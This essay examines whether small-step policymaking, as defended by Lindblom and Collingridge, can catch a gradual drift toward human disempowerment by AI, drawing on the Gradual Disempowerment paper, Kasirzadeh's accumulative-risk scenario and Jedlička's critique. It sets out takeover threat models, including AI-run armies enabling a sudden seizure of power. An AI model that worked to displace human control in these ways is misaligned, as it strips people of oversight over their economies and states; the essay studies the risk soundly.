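# Can incremental policymaking govern a drift toward human disempowerment by AI?

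## What incremental policymaking is, and what a drift toward disempowerment would be

Incremental policymaking, or incrementalism, means making small changes to existing policy, learning from the results and changing it again. Comprehensive policymaking, which political scientists also call synoptic, starts with goals, compares all the main options against them and adopts a complete design. Scholars have argued over the two approaches since the 1950s, mostly about budgets, roads and welfare. The argument now also applies to artificial intelligence. Governments regulate AI mostly in small, separate steps, and some researchers think people could lose control of their economies, cultures and states in much the same way, by delegating to machines in many steps that each look reasonable. If they are right, an important question is whether governments can notice, add up and reverse such losses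 through piecemeal regulation, or whether they have to make some choices comprehensively and in advance.

### The root and the branch

The best-known defence of incrementalism is Charles Lindblom's *The science of "muddling" through* (1959). It opens with an administrator who must set policy on inflation. He could start by ranking every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable business profit, the safety of small savings and avoiding a stock market crash. He would then have to work out how much of each value is worth how much of every other, which means finding out what a whole society cares about. Next he would list every possible policy, from abolishing prices and markets to abolishing public controls. Finally, he would use price theory to compare them all and choose the policy that yielded the most value.

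In practice, an administrator starts with a simple aim, such as keeping prices stable, and takes into account one or two others that complicate it. He disregards most other things society values. He considers the few policies that occur to him, most of them familiar from earlier disputes, and asks how each would differ from what the government already does. Then he picks one, expects it to work only in part, and returns to the problem later.

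Lindblom called the exhaustive procedure the root method, because it starts again from fundamentals each time. The modest one he called the branch method, because it grows outward from present policy. A teaching page, the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, reproduces his table of the differences, which in plainer words comes to this:

| | Root (comprehensive) | Branch (incremental) |
|---|---|---|
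| Goals | Settle them before studying the options | Work them out while choosing among policies |
| Means and ends | Fix the ends, then look for means | Often impossible to separate |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the chosen ends | Analysts agree on it, whatever their reasons |
| Scope of the study | Every important factor | Leaves out important outcomes, options and values |
| Use of theory | Heavy | Slight; a run of comparisons does most of the work |

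The fourth row makes the branch method look negligent, as Lindblom knew. He spends most of his case for the method trying to show why leaving out important things need not end badly.

### Why Lindblom preferred small steps

Part of the answer is that the root method also leaves things out, but by accident. Lindblom (1961) used the federal budget as his example in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages, the committee hearings on it ran to many thousands more, and about $70 billion was at stake. No person or committee could make the thousands of comparisons needed for a true overview. Splitting the work among subcommittees helps, but someone still has to fit the parts together, and each subcommittee develops its own aims. Lindblom thought some problems were so far beyond human capacity that a person would do better to flip a coin than to attempt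 a reasoned solution. He quoted Charles Hitch, who had practised operations research (the mathematical study of decisions) at the RAND Corporation. Hitch believed that operations research models could include most of the factors that mattered to traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but almost none of those that mattered to a major foreign-policy decision.

The root method also needs someone to state the goals, which is hard in a democracy. Voters choose a candidate who holds many positions, so no one can tell from a victory which of them the voters wanted. Most budget choices never come up in a campaign. One legislator treats a tax cut as an end in itself while another treats it as a means to full employment. The branch method avoids this problem because people who disagree about goals can still agree on a policy. In Lindblom's example, a group backs a sales tax for quite different reasons.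 He also thought people often discover what they value while choosing, like a car buyer who gives no thought to looks until he begins to compare cars.

The 1959 article gives four ways in which small changes protect a policymaker from lasting mistakes, in a passage that Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020) reprints. He learns from earlier steps what similar steps are likely to do. He never has to predict the effects of a large change, because he never expects one step to settle the problem. He can test his previous forecast with each new step. He can often remedy a past error fairly quickly.

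Acquisition Talk, a blog on American defence procurement, contrasts this with the Pentagon's habit of fixing a weapon's requirements, costs and support plans for decades ahead at a single milestone. Officials don't reopen these decisions because doing so would make them look incompetent. The blog gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which the Pentagon would probably not have approved in 2001 had it known the outcome, yet the programme survives every challenge. A whole design that a government adopts in advance can be as hard to revisit as any accumulation of small steps.

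The quick remedy is also the weakest of the four protections, because it depends on policies being reversible. Leslie Pal's *Assessing incrementalism* lists reversibility among five assumptions behind Lindblom's theory, and research on path dependency, the tendency of early choices to lock in later ones, gives reason to doubt that assumption.

Lindblom's remaining argument matters most for AI. Each policymaker who uses the branch method ignores important consequences, but he argued that somebody else is usually considering them. In the part of the article reproduced in Marketing Variety's *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012), he supposed that every value one agency neglected was a major concern of at least one other. Every important interest would then have what he called a watchdog, which could repair the damage other agencies did or anticipate and prevent it. He thought the United States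 came close to this, because its citizens can organise around almost any interest they share and its agencies respond to the pressure. For instance, no part of the government had an overall policy on the distribution of income, but one emerged from the dealings of farm groups, labour unions, school boards, tax authorities and many others.

Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment. Groups that each defend their own interest coordinate by bargaining, without a central planner. They need not even talk to each other. In a version Lindblom took from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, each decision-maker repeatedly adjusts to the positions of the others until none has a reason to change its own.

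He admitted that some watchdogs are too weak, and that one agency may destroy a value before another can act to protect it. But he argued that any form of organisation, including central planning, runs this risk.

The clearest example of how late a watchdog may act is in the 1961 chapter. A president and his advisers agree on a large highway programme to strengthen defence, ease traffic and promote economic development. They give no thought to road deaths, toll-road profits, the destruction of homes or church attendance. The states and the toll-road authorities speak up as soon as the plan reaches Congress, if not before, and other interests press the officials who carry it out. Years later, churchmen notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to counter the habit, perhaps without ever connecting it with the highway programme. Lindblom found nothing wrong with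 this. He wrote that sometimes nobody will act to protect a neglected value until a decade later, when the danger to it has become clear.

A decade's delay is tolerable if the churches still have congregations, money and influence when they finally object. Incremental policymaking lets a society notice harm late, provided the harm has not meanwhile weakened the people who would have to object. It also lets a society deal with each harm separately, so nobody in the highway story ever assesses the combined effects of the roads.

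### Small steps and small studies

In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom distinguished two ideas that readers of his article twenty years earlier had tended to confuse. Incremental politics is change by small steps, while incremental analysis is study limited to a few familiar options, with much left out. They often occur together, but either can occur alone. A central bank takes a small step after extensive study when it spends weeks modelling before moving its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point. President Nixon's freeze on wages and prices in August 1971 was a very large step after hurried study, with his advisers working out the details over a weekend at Camp David.

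A government may have good reasons to legislate piece by piece, but it can still pay someone to study the combined effects of its laws. The Utah page draws a similar lesson from Lindblom, and recommends building measures of success and review dates into each programme and preferring steps that leave later options open.

Lindblom observed in 1979 that a rapid series of small changes can transform a society sooner than an occasional major reform. He was answering critics who thought incrementalism would leave things as they are. That speed is a concern when the small changes add up to something nobody would have chosen.

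By then he had also lost some of his confidence in the watchdogs. In *Politics and Markets* (1977) he described the privileged position of business in democracies and a problem he called circularity, in which elites persuade the public to ask only for what the elites already want to give. Pressure groups can then be numerous and vocal yet defend very little. Other critics objected that some projects, such as a moon landing, are worth nothing half done.

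### Gradual disempowerment

Human influence is the degree to which what people want shapes what economies, cultures and states do. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of that influence as AI replaces people in many small steps. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts it with the more familiar scenario of an abrupt AI takeover. In the paper's account, the loss doesn't require any AI system to seek power. Firms, public offices and audiences keep choosing AI where it is cheaper or better, and institutions that once depended on people come to need them less. The loss could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer, through capital they own or payments from the state, but they have less say in economic decisions and the economy turns toward ends that have little to do with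 them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

Absolute loss would be hard to miss, but relative loss might be mistaken for success because output and incomes would both be rising. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of apparent prosperity to mask the shift in power. This is a difficult case for Lindblom, who relies on watchdogs to object when someone is hurt, because a household that is better off than last year has no obvious grievance.

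### Policy drift and the $7.25 wage

Lindblom's administrator always comes back to adjust a policy, but real legislatures often don't, and the policy's effects can change a great deal while they wait. Lindblom partly recognized this in 1961, when he remarked that "a policy is not always a decision". The political scientist Jacob Hacker made the idea precise in the early 2000s in his work on the American welfare state. He used "policy drift" to mean a change in what a rule achieves because circumstances changed while the rule stayed the same. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen placed drift among several kinds of slow institutional change. Another is layering, in which lawmakers add new rules on top of old ones without replacing them.

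The federal minimum wage in the United States shows both incremental policymaking and drift. It has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Minimum Wage*, Congress has raised the wage 22 times since creating it in 1938 but has never tied it to inflation, so its real value tends to fall when Congress doesn't raise it.

Anyone can work out the size of the fall from two numbers. The consumer price index for all urban consumers stood at 215.351 in July 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2009). For October 2026, the latest month available, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 337.511. The value of today's wage in July 2009 dollars is therefore

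$7.25 × 215.351 ÷ 337.511 = $4.63

which is a loss of 36.2 per cent. To buy what it bought in 2009, the wage would have to be $11.36.

The loss was faster in the last five of those seventeen years, when prices rose by 22.0 per cent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*, 2026) and about $1.02 of the $2.62 was lost. The rule stayed the same throughout, but higher inflation caused in five years a loss that might otherwise have taken eight or more.

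A bill to cut the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $4.63 would have needed a sponsor, a debate and a majority in Congress, whereas drift produced the same cut in real terms through inaction alone. Drift therefore favours whoever can block legislation. After the midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats both houses of Congress, their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, said the wage had to rise. But *Jeffries says minimum wage must "be raised"* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at most 56 seats in the Senate, too few to overcome a filibuster without Republican votes. The present gap between increases is already the longest since 1938, and Fortune (2026) put the wage's real value at its lowest in 70 years.

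A serious objection to this account is that many states have set minimum wages above the federal one. *The $7.25 Minimum Wage Myth* (Bourne and Miller, 2026), a briefing from the libertarian Cato Institute, looks at the minimum that actually applies where people live, whether state or federal. Weighted by working-age population, it rose from $7.45 in 2010 to $12.13 in 2026, an increase of 8 per cent after inflation. Lindblom would have recognised the pattern, since other lawmakers took up what Congress neglected, and for much of the country they more than repaired the damage. But the national average conceals the 20 states where $7.25 still applies, including Texas and Pennsylvania, where workers on the minimum gained nothing from these increases. The federal rule therefore drifted badly, and the system around it partly made up for that.

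Drift in the minimum wage is easy to measure because a government office publishes a price index every month. Most drift has no such measure. Beland and Powell, writing on social policy, describe scholars who can hardly settle whether a welfare state has changed until they agree on what to measure. A law might require a human official to sign every decision on a benefit claim. If the official comes to sign whatever a computer program recommends, the law loses most of its effect while its wording stays the same, and there is no equivalent of a price index for calculating how much has been lost.

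### The Collingridge dilemma and four questions

Waiting for better evidence can make a technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control early, when its effects are unknown, and hardest to control once they are known, because by then people have built their work and towns around it. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time people understood how cars would affect congestion and suburbs, they already depended on them.

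The dilemma is a problem for both of Lindblom's methods. The root method requires forecasts at the stage when they are least reliable, while the branch method depends on results that may arrive after the technology has become hard to correct. Collingridge advised putting less effort into prediction and more into keeping a technology open to change after it has spread. Lindblom also relied on remedying errors quickly, but Collingridge thought people had to arrange for this deliberately.

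We can ask four questions about any programme, treaty or law in which small steps add up, and the minimum wage is a first example of how to use them.

The loss has to show up in something that somebody observes while there is still time to act on it. A loss of wages shows up every month.

Many people may each notice part of a loss without anyone adding up the total. Economists at several think tanks do keep a running total for the minimum wage, though they disagree about whether to count state minimums.

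Congress could reverse this drift with one act restoring the minimum wage to $11.36, though that would not return seventeen years of lost pay. In other cases, the skills, staff or bargaining power needed to reverse a drift may be gone.

A decision point is a moment at which a government must choose openly whether to continue, limit or stop a whole course of development. It can be brought about by a trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance that obliges someone to act when it is met. A scandal or a court can also force a decision without any plan. The federal minimum wage has no trigger. Even if prices doubled again, the law would not require Congress to hold a vote.

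## The argument that small, reasonable steps can add up to a loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of control that results from people's actions, most of them sensible, whereas the federal minimum wage lost over a third of its value because Congress did not act. For example, a firm gives its bookkeeping to an AI system that makes fewer mistakes than its clerks did. A ministry has another system draft its letters to citizens, so they get answers sooner. Neither the firm nor the ministry means to give up control, and both could defend the choice to an auditor.

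Kulveit and colleagues put the paper online in January 2025. Later that year, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) made the same case in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. It is a position paper, so it argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment. In October 2026, Shaun Raviv introduced the idea to a general audience in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

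Much AI safety research is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if that research succeeds. Even a perfectly obedient system does work that its owner used to need other people to do.

### Six claims

In plainer words than the authors use, the argument goes like this:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
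2. People keep these systems working for them in two ways. They act on them directly, for instance by voting and buying, and the systems also cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As the systems come to need human work and thought less, people lose some of both kinds of control, and the results may move away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
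5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If they go wrong together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The authors count that last outcome as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential, whether or not anyone dies.

The fourth claim is the easiest to accept. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, used clickbait as an example in an August 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. Viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait, and its makers know what they are making, but any maker who switches to long educational videos loses the audience. Giving every video-maker an obedient AI assistant would not change what the market rewards.

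The argument depends mostly on the claim that people lose control when institutions need them less, and that claim depends on the difference between the two kinds of control.

### Voting, buying and being needed

People exercise explicit control when they vote for a party or refuse to buy a product. Implicit control requires no such act. A government that lives on taxes from wages has reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, even in a year without an election. A general who wants to seize power has to persuade soldiers to follow him. Duvenaud pointed out that if a stranger announces on the radio today that he is the new president, people can call soldiers they know and ask whether it's true. If the army consisted of robots, there would be no soldiers to call, and whoever held the administrator's password would have power.

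Kulveit and colleagues say the importance of implicit control is hard to recognise because we have never been without it. This also makes the claim hard to test. Even very cruel governments needed farmers and soldiers, so we have no record of how a government behaves when it needs neither.

The evidence is therefore indirect. Duvenaud took one piece of it from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In this account, Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets were beating knights and poorly armed peasants, and musket armies needed educated men. The Prussian elite disliked the idea but gave in to military competition. Duvenaud thinks the process could reverse once an educated population no longer makes a state stronger. But Prussia remained an absolute monarchy long after it opened its schools, so the state's need for educated people cannot alone explain how they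 later gained a say in government.

A closer comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income from something like oil and so have little need to tax their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have a similar effect, because a government that draws its revenue from them has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Duvenaud's example was Saudi Arabia, where the princes' many cousins hold comfortable jobs with little to do and can expect to lose them if they make trouble. They are well off but have almost no political freedom, as people would under relative disempowerment.

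He also named Norway, where a strong democratic government committed itself to sharing the oil money. Norway is a difficulty for the argument because it had working democratic institutions before it had oil, just as today's democracies would have theirs before AI profits arrived. But Norway still needs its people to staff the hospitals and the army and to pay tax on their wages. The oil states show that a government can become less answerable to its people when it needs their taxes less, though this doesn't always happen. They don't show what happens when a government doesn't need its people's work either.

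### Repairs that move the problem elsewhere

If AI takes most paid work, the obvious response is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. Household budgets would recover, but the state would depend on AI companies for its revenue, and citizens would depend on the state for their income.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how such a repair could fail. Companies that profit from replacing people have both the money and the motive to influence politics and public opinion. They win more favourable rules, which bring them more money. State action meant to protect people's economic power therefore puts the state itself under pressure from these companies.

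Duvenaud described the next stage to 80,000 Hours. Today one person's success at work rarely leaves a neighbour much worse off. If everybody lives on a payment from a fixed public fund, each group can get more only by persuading the government that it deserves more than somebody else. Unemployed citizens would have the time and motive to become full-time activists. He expects governments to find this intolerable and to restrict protest. Job losses would by then have led to a loss of political freedom, which the ministry of labour would have no reason to record.

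The starting point of the trouble is open to dispute. *Memetic Capture* (2026) places it in culture, because people get from culture the values they use to govern everything else. The paper says that social media algorithms radicalised politics and changed election results, but it cites only one work, from 2014, as evidence. The weaker claim that a problem can move between systems doesn't depend on where the problem starts.

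Incremental policymaking is poorly suited to dealing with this kind of drift. Lindblom's administrator would judge the basic income by whether it replaced lost wages and leave others to deal with its side effects.

### Lindblom's safeguards

Lindblom thought small steps were safe because policymakers learn from each one, somebody defends every important interest, and errors are quick to correct. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, all three conditions would weaken, largely for the same reason.

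The early results would be encouraging. Duvenaud expects the average person to do very well in the short run, as services improve and prices fall. This could last a long time. He expects absolute disempowerment only later, after the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy is scarce. An administrator who compares each year with the one before would conclude that delegation works, and he would be right about every year he had studied. But those years would be the wrong cases for judging what comes later. A tax office that replaces a tenth of its clerks learns a lot about replacing the next tenth, but almost nothing about how a state treats people once it no longer needs them as taxpayers.

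Watchdogs would have a different problem, because the event that gives them a reason to object would also take away their power to do so. A trade union can stop a factory because the factory needs its members. If the members object only after machines have taken their jobs, they can no longer strike. The churches in Lindblom's highway story did not face this problem. Duvenaud gave the example of the Canadian truckers who drove to the capital during the pandemic and honked for weeks to protest a vaccine rule. They could do this because they had trucks, and he said nobody will be able to in a country where freight is driverless.

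People would still have votes, but partisan mutual adjustment is a form of bargaining, and a group with nothing to withhold has little leverage. Lindblom's later worry about circularity also applies, since the companies that profit from replacing people would have the most money to spend on influencing public opinion.

Competition puts whoever acts first to correct an error at a disadvantage. Duvenaud compared a hospital that puts a human surgeon in charge when machines operate better to a surgeon who lets a child hold the knife. People would think the hospital irresponsible, even if they all wished that human surgeons still had work. A hospital could not reverse the change alone, and perhaps a country could not either. The pressure may also begin before machines can replace anyone outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and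 AI.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) joins these failures into one chain. Institutions come to treat human deliberation as a bottleneck because it is slower than a machine. They delegate more to machines, people lose the skills they no longer use, and without those skills people cannot contest the machines' decisions. The paper is set around 2049, so the chain is a hypothesis about institutions that don't exist yet. The argument that small steps lead to a loss of control depends most on the paper's claim that each delegation makes the earlier ones harder to undo.

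### An invented example of cumulative delegation

A small model shows how much depends on that claim. All of its numbers are invented.

A society begins with 100 per cent of its human influence. Each time it delegates a task to AI, it receives a single benefit of 1 unit and loses 2 per cent of whatever influence remains. It can undo a delegation for a price. The price starts from 0.5 units, and every delegation the society makes, including the first, raises it by 3 per cent, because people forget how to do the work and build other things around the machines. After *n* delegations:

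influence remaining = 0.98ⁿ

cost of undoing one delegation = 0.5 × 1.03ⁿ

As long as undoing a delegation takes less than 1 unit, the society can undo a mistake using what it gained from it. After 23 delegations, undoing one takes 0.99 units. After 24, it takes 1.02 units, and about 62 per cent of human influence remains. After 35, it takes 1.41 units, and less than half of human influence remains.

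Step 24 looks like any other step to the people who take it, and it brings the same benefit. It removes about 1.3 percentage points of influence, compared with 2 for the first step, so anyone who watched only the latest loss would think the problem was fading. The timing of the first review matters a great deal. A government that added up the total every ten steps would find that turning back would take 0.67 units at its first review and 0.90 at its second, and it could still do so at either. If it waited thirty steps, turning back would already take 1.21 units.

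These results depend heavily on the 3 per cent. If the price grows at a rate *g* per step, it passes 1 unit after ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) steps, which gives:

| Growth in the cost of undoing, per step | First step at which undoing costs more than 1 unit | Influence remaining then |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | No such point |
| 1% | 70 | 24% |
| 3% | 24 | 62% |
| 5% | 15 | 74% |
| 10% | 8 | 85% |

With no growth, the society still loses half its influence by step 35, but it can turn back at any time because reversing a step takes only half of what that step earned. With 10 per cent growth, it passes the point where it can afford to turn back while it still has 85 per cent of its influence and little reason for alarm.

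The model may also be too pessimistic in assuming that the price stays high while the society retreats. If the price instead fell back along the same path as people relearned their old jobs, the society could still undo the whole sequence as late as step 41, when it would have 44 per cent of its influence left.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes losing influence from losing the means to recover it, and counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both. Dependence on machines does not establish either loss, since most of us depend on electricity and still decide who regulates it.

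Nobody has measured a real-world counterpart to the 3 per cent, but there are reasons to think it is above zero. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) expects firms to make AI reliable mostly by rebuilding human work around it, and a firm that has rebuilt its offices for machines can't simply rehire its clerks. Duvenaud expects investors to lose interest in universities once machines offer a better return than educated people, which would leave fewer people to rehire. But AI could also make reversing course easier by teaching lost skills quickly or by helping governments agree to act together. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that AI will improve people's ability to see what is happening and coordinate, but that it isn't clear whether this or the competitive pressure will be stronger.

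### Harms that accumulate until something breaks

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with decisive risk, in which a superintelligent machine causes an abrupt disaster, as most writing on the subject assumes. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where many minor emissions add up to a large total.

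Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Any one of these problems might be survivable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news. Governments dealing with emergencies at home cannot organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

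In this version, people are plainly being hurt for years before the end. Lindblom's watchdogs would have plenty to object to, and many would object. The failure is in assessing how the harms add up. Kasirzadeh describes a "risk fragmentation problem," in which experts assess privacy, discrimination, cyberattacks and extinction under separate schemes, leaving gaps where risks can build up unnoticed. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track dangers to the whole banking system. That would suit incremental politics quite well, because legislatures could still pass laws piece by piece, provided somebody had the job of studying them together.

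Her scenario is a thought experiment, and she calls for computer simulations to develop it. She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but because most economies recovered, it does little to show that the world cannot recover from them.

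Duvenaud expects the two patterns to combine. He guesses that people's ties to the state will weaken gradually, perhaps until machines run much of the army, and that someone will then take power quickly in a coup or something like it. The gradual weakening makes a coup easier, so a government that prepared only for coups might miss the period when preventing one would be easiest.

### The remedies and their limits

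Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, but they propose some measures. They want researchers to develop indicators of human influence and governments to limit how much influence passes to AI. Laws could reserve critical decisions for people or restrict AI systems from owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue could fund human participation in important work. To strengthen human influence, they propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue faithfully for the people they serve. They also call for research on how to keep whole economies and states serving people, which is a much larger problem than making a single machine obey.

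A legislature could pass most of these laws one at a time, but they can drift, like the rule that an official must sign every benefit decision. The research also has far to go. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might fail to detect subtle losses of control until they have already given up their authority. It adds that, even within the military, the concept still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. Without a clear definition, legislators would struggle to set a legal limit on loss of control.

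Duvenaud suspects that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination rather than national laws alone, since a country that held back by itself would fall behind. He also finds that prospect frightening, because the world could get stuck with the wrong arrangement. Incremental national steps may be too weak to hold against competition, but a comprehensive worldwide design would have to be right at a time when nobody knows enough to write it.

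### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds it implausible that a society would be passive enough to drift all the way into disempowerment. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh count only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it, such as strikes, political movements and revolts.

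His reason is that people act on what they expect. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. A prediction can also help to make itself false. If enough people believe that AI is about to take control of society, they may organise to stop it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which these expectations become strong enough to redirect the development of AI, which could happen before the technology that people fear arrives.

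History gives Jedlička some support. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks the professionals whom AI now threatens may organise better than earlier workers could. He also expects people whose living depends on AI companies to form a bloc to defend them. He doesn't expect all countries to move together, and he sees many possible paths, including some that reverse. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's ruling party tightly controls both the technology and the public debate about it.

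Both papers allow for corrective feedback, so the charge that they count only reinforcing feedback is overstated. Kasirzadeh draws her path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries, and mentions a threshold beyond which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues assume that corrective feedback works today, since their argument is about why it would stop working. But neither paper gives much space to successful protests, and Jedlička is right that history contains many.

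His conclusions from the examples are less convincing. He concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting direct effect. The screenwriters did better, but they won limits on how studios may use AI because the studios needed scripts. Their strike is a good example of implicit control because it shows that people can resist while they are needed, which Kulveit and colleagues would readily accept.

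Duvenaud gave the best answer any of the authors has given to this kind of objection in an interview a year before Jedlička's paper. He thinks people may see the danger clearly and still fail to act together, just as everyone in a growing company can watch it become more bureaucratic without stopping it. He expects politicians to promise to protect jobs from AI and then find that they have no workable way to slow automation. He also allows for conflict, but in his account the unemployed protest so effectively that governments take away their freedom to protest, so resistance speeds up the loss of control.

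His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that people ought to be stronger if they have more free time than ever and AI systems to help them organise. He also doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to force a prime minister to strip citizens of their rights. Duvenaud agreed that early and determined coordination could prevent a loss of control. Tom Davidson, a researcher who wrote a response to the paper, argued that people with money would remain the big spenders, so culture would continue to follow their tastes. Duvenaud conceded that this human market might survive, but said it would be tiny beside the machine economy and could be swept aside. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people should fail to keep even a small share of the wealth for ever.

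Despite these concessions, Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. "Doom" here means the destruction of much of what humanity values. The figure is one well-informed person's judgement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and the odds of Duvenaud's broader kind of doom are no easier to calculate.

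The two sides partly agree. Jedlička accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that people could lose control permanently even without a fight. He can imagine events unfolding gradually, as the argument describes, for a long time before unrest breaks out, seemingly from nowhere. Much would then depend on whether people could still stop the factories and trucks. He offers no way to predict this, because revolutions have surprised even the people who took part in them, and he warns that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacked.

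## The Apollo programme and policies that fail when done by halves

A failed revolt can leave people worse off than no revolt. Some government programmes carry a milder risk, which is that they achieve almost nothing below a certain size. If limits on AI are like this, a legislature that adopts them a little at a time may accept their drawbacks and still not keep people in control.

Paul Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, gave the classic account of such programmes, with crewed space flight as his case. He thought political scientists had come to treat all policy as divisible goods, which a government hands out piece by piece to whoever has power or a well-publicised need. Farm subsidies fit that description. If Congress halves the money, farmers get roughly half the help. Schulman called policies like a moon landing indivisible, because half the money won't produce half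 the benefit.

### NASA's rise and fall

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The United States had sent one astronaut into space by then, for 15 minutes. The federal government's historical budget tables show what followed:

| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $0.4 billion | 0.4% |
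| 1962 | $1.3 billion | 1.2% |
| 1964 | $4.2 billion | 3.5% |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% |
| 1968 | $4.7 billion | 2.7% |
| 1970 | $3.8 billion | 1.9% |
| 1972 | $3.4 billion | 1.5% |
| 1974 | $3.3 billion | 1.2% |

Spending doubled in fiscal 1963. At the peak about 400,000 people worked on the space programme, most of them for contractors. Between 1966 and 1974 spending fell by 45 per cent in cash terms and by nearly two-thirds after inflation.

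In Schulman's account, an indivisible policy has to pass a threshold before it works. NASA needed launch pads, test stands, tracking stations and thousands of engineers at about the same time, and none of these was much use without the others. Beyond the threshold, growth reinforced itself. An exciting goal attracted good engineers, whose successes brought public support and more money. The process could also reverse. When money became scarce, ambitious people left, the plans grew duller and Congress had less reason to pay for them. Schulman concluded that such a policy has no stable middle ground between growth and decay, so NASA could not keep exploring at a moderate pace. His evidence included a report in *Science* that space scientists were resigning in August 1969, the month after the first landing.

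NASA was at its most ambitious that same month. On 4 August it presented a Mars plan to a committee that President Nixon had asked to consider what should follow Apollo. A crew would leave on 12 November 1981 and arrive on 9 August 1982 (Logsdon, 2014, *Lessons from the Past*). According to a Harvard Business School account of the International Space Station, the committee then recommended a space station around the Earth, another around the Moon, a lunar base and a Mars mission, all within two decades and all served by reusable shuttles. The government decisively rejected the Mars plan within six months of hearing it. In 1972 Nixon approved the shuttle but not the stations. The shuttle flew for seventeen years before astronauts began to assemble the International Space Station. In that time it launched satellites and was used to repair a space telescope, so it was useful without the rest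 of the plan, though much less useful than its designers had intended.

The budget figures support Schulman less clearly than they seem to. Spending peaked three years before the landing, when NASA had already paid for much of what it needed to build, and many large construction projects would show a similar curve. In later work with the mathematician Bassein, Schulman noted that weapons programmes can have heavy start-up costs followed by cheaper years (Bassein and Schulman, 1985, *Modelling the growth (and decline) of federal agencies and programs*). The Vietnam War was also competing for the money.

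NASA did eventually settle at a moderate level of funding. Since the mid-1970s it has received about 1 per cent of federal spending or less, and it has kept sending people into orbit for most of that time, but nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit in the fifty years after December 1972. The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin recounts that when the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, members of Congress complained that the crewed programme was risking lives without a clear objective. President Bush answered in 2004 with a new plan for the Moon and Mars. An agency can evidently survive for decades on too little funding for its original purpose.

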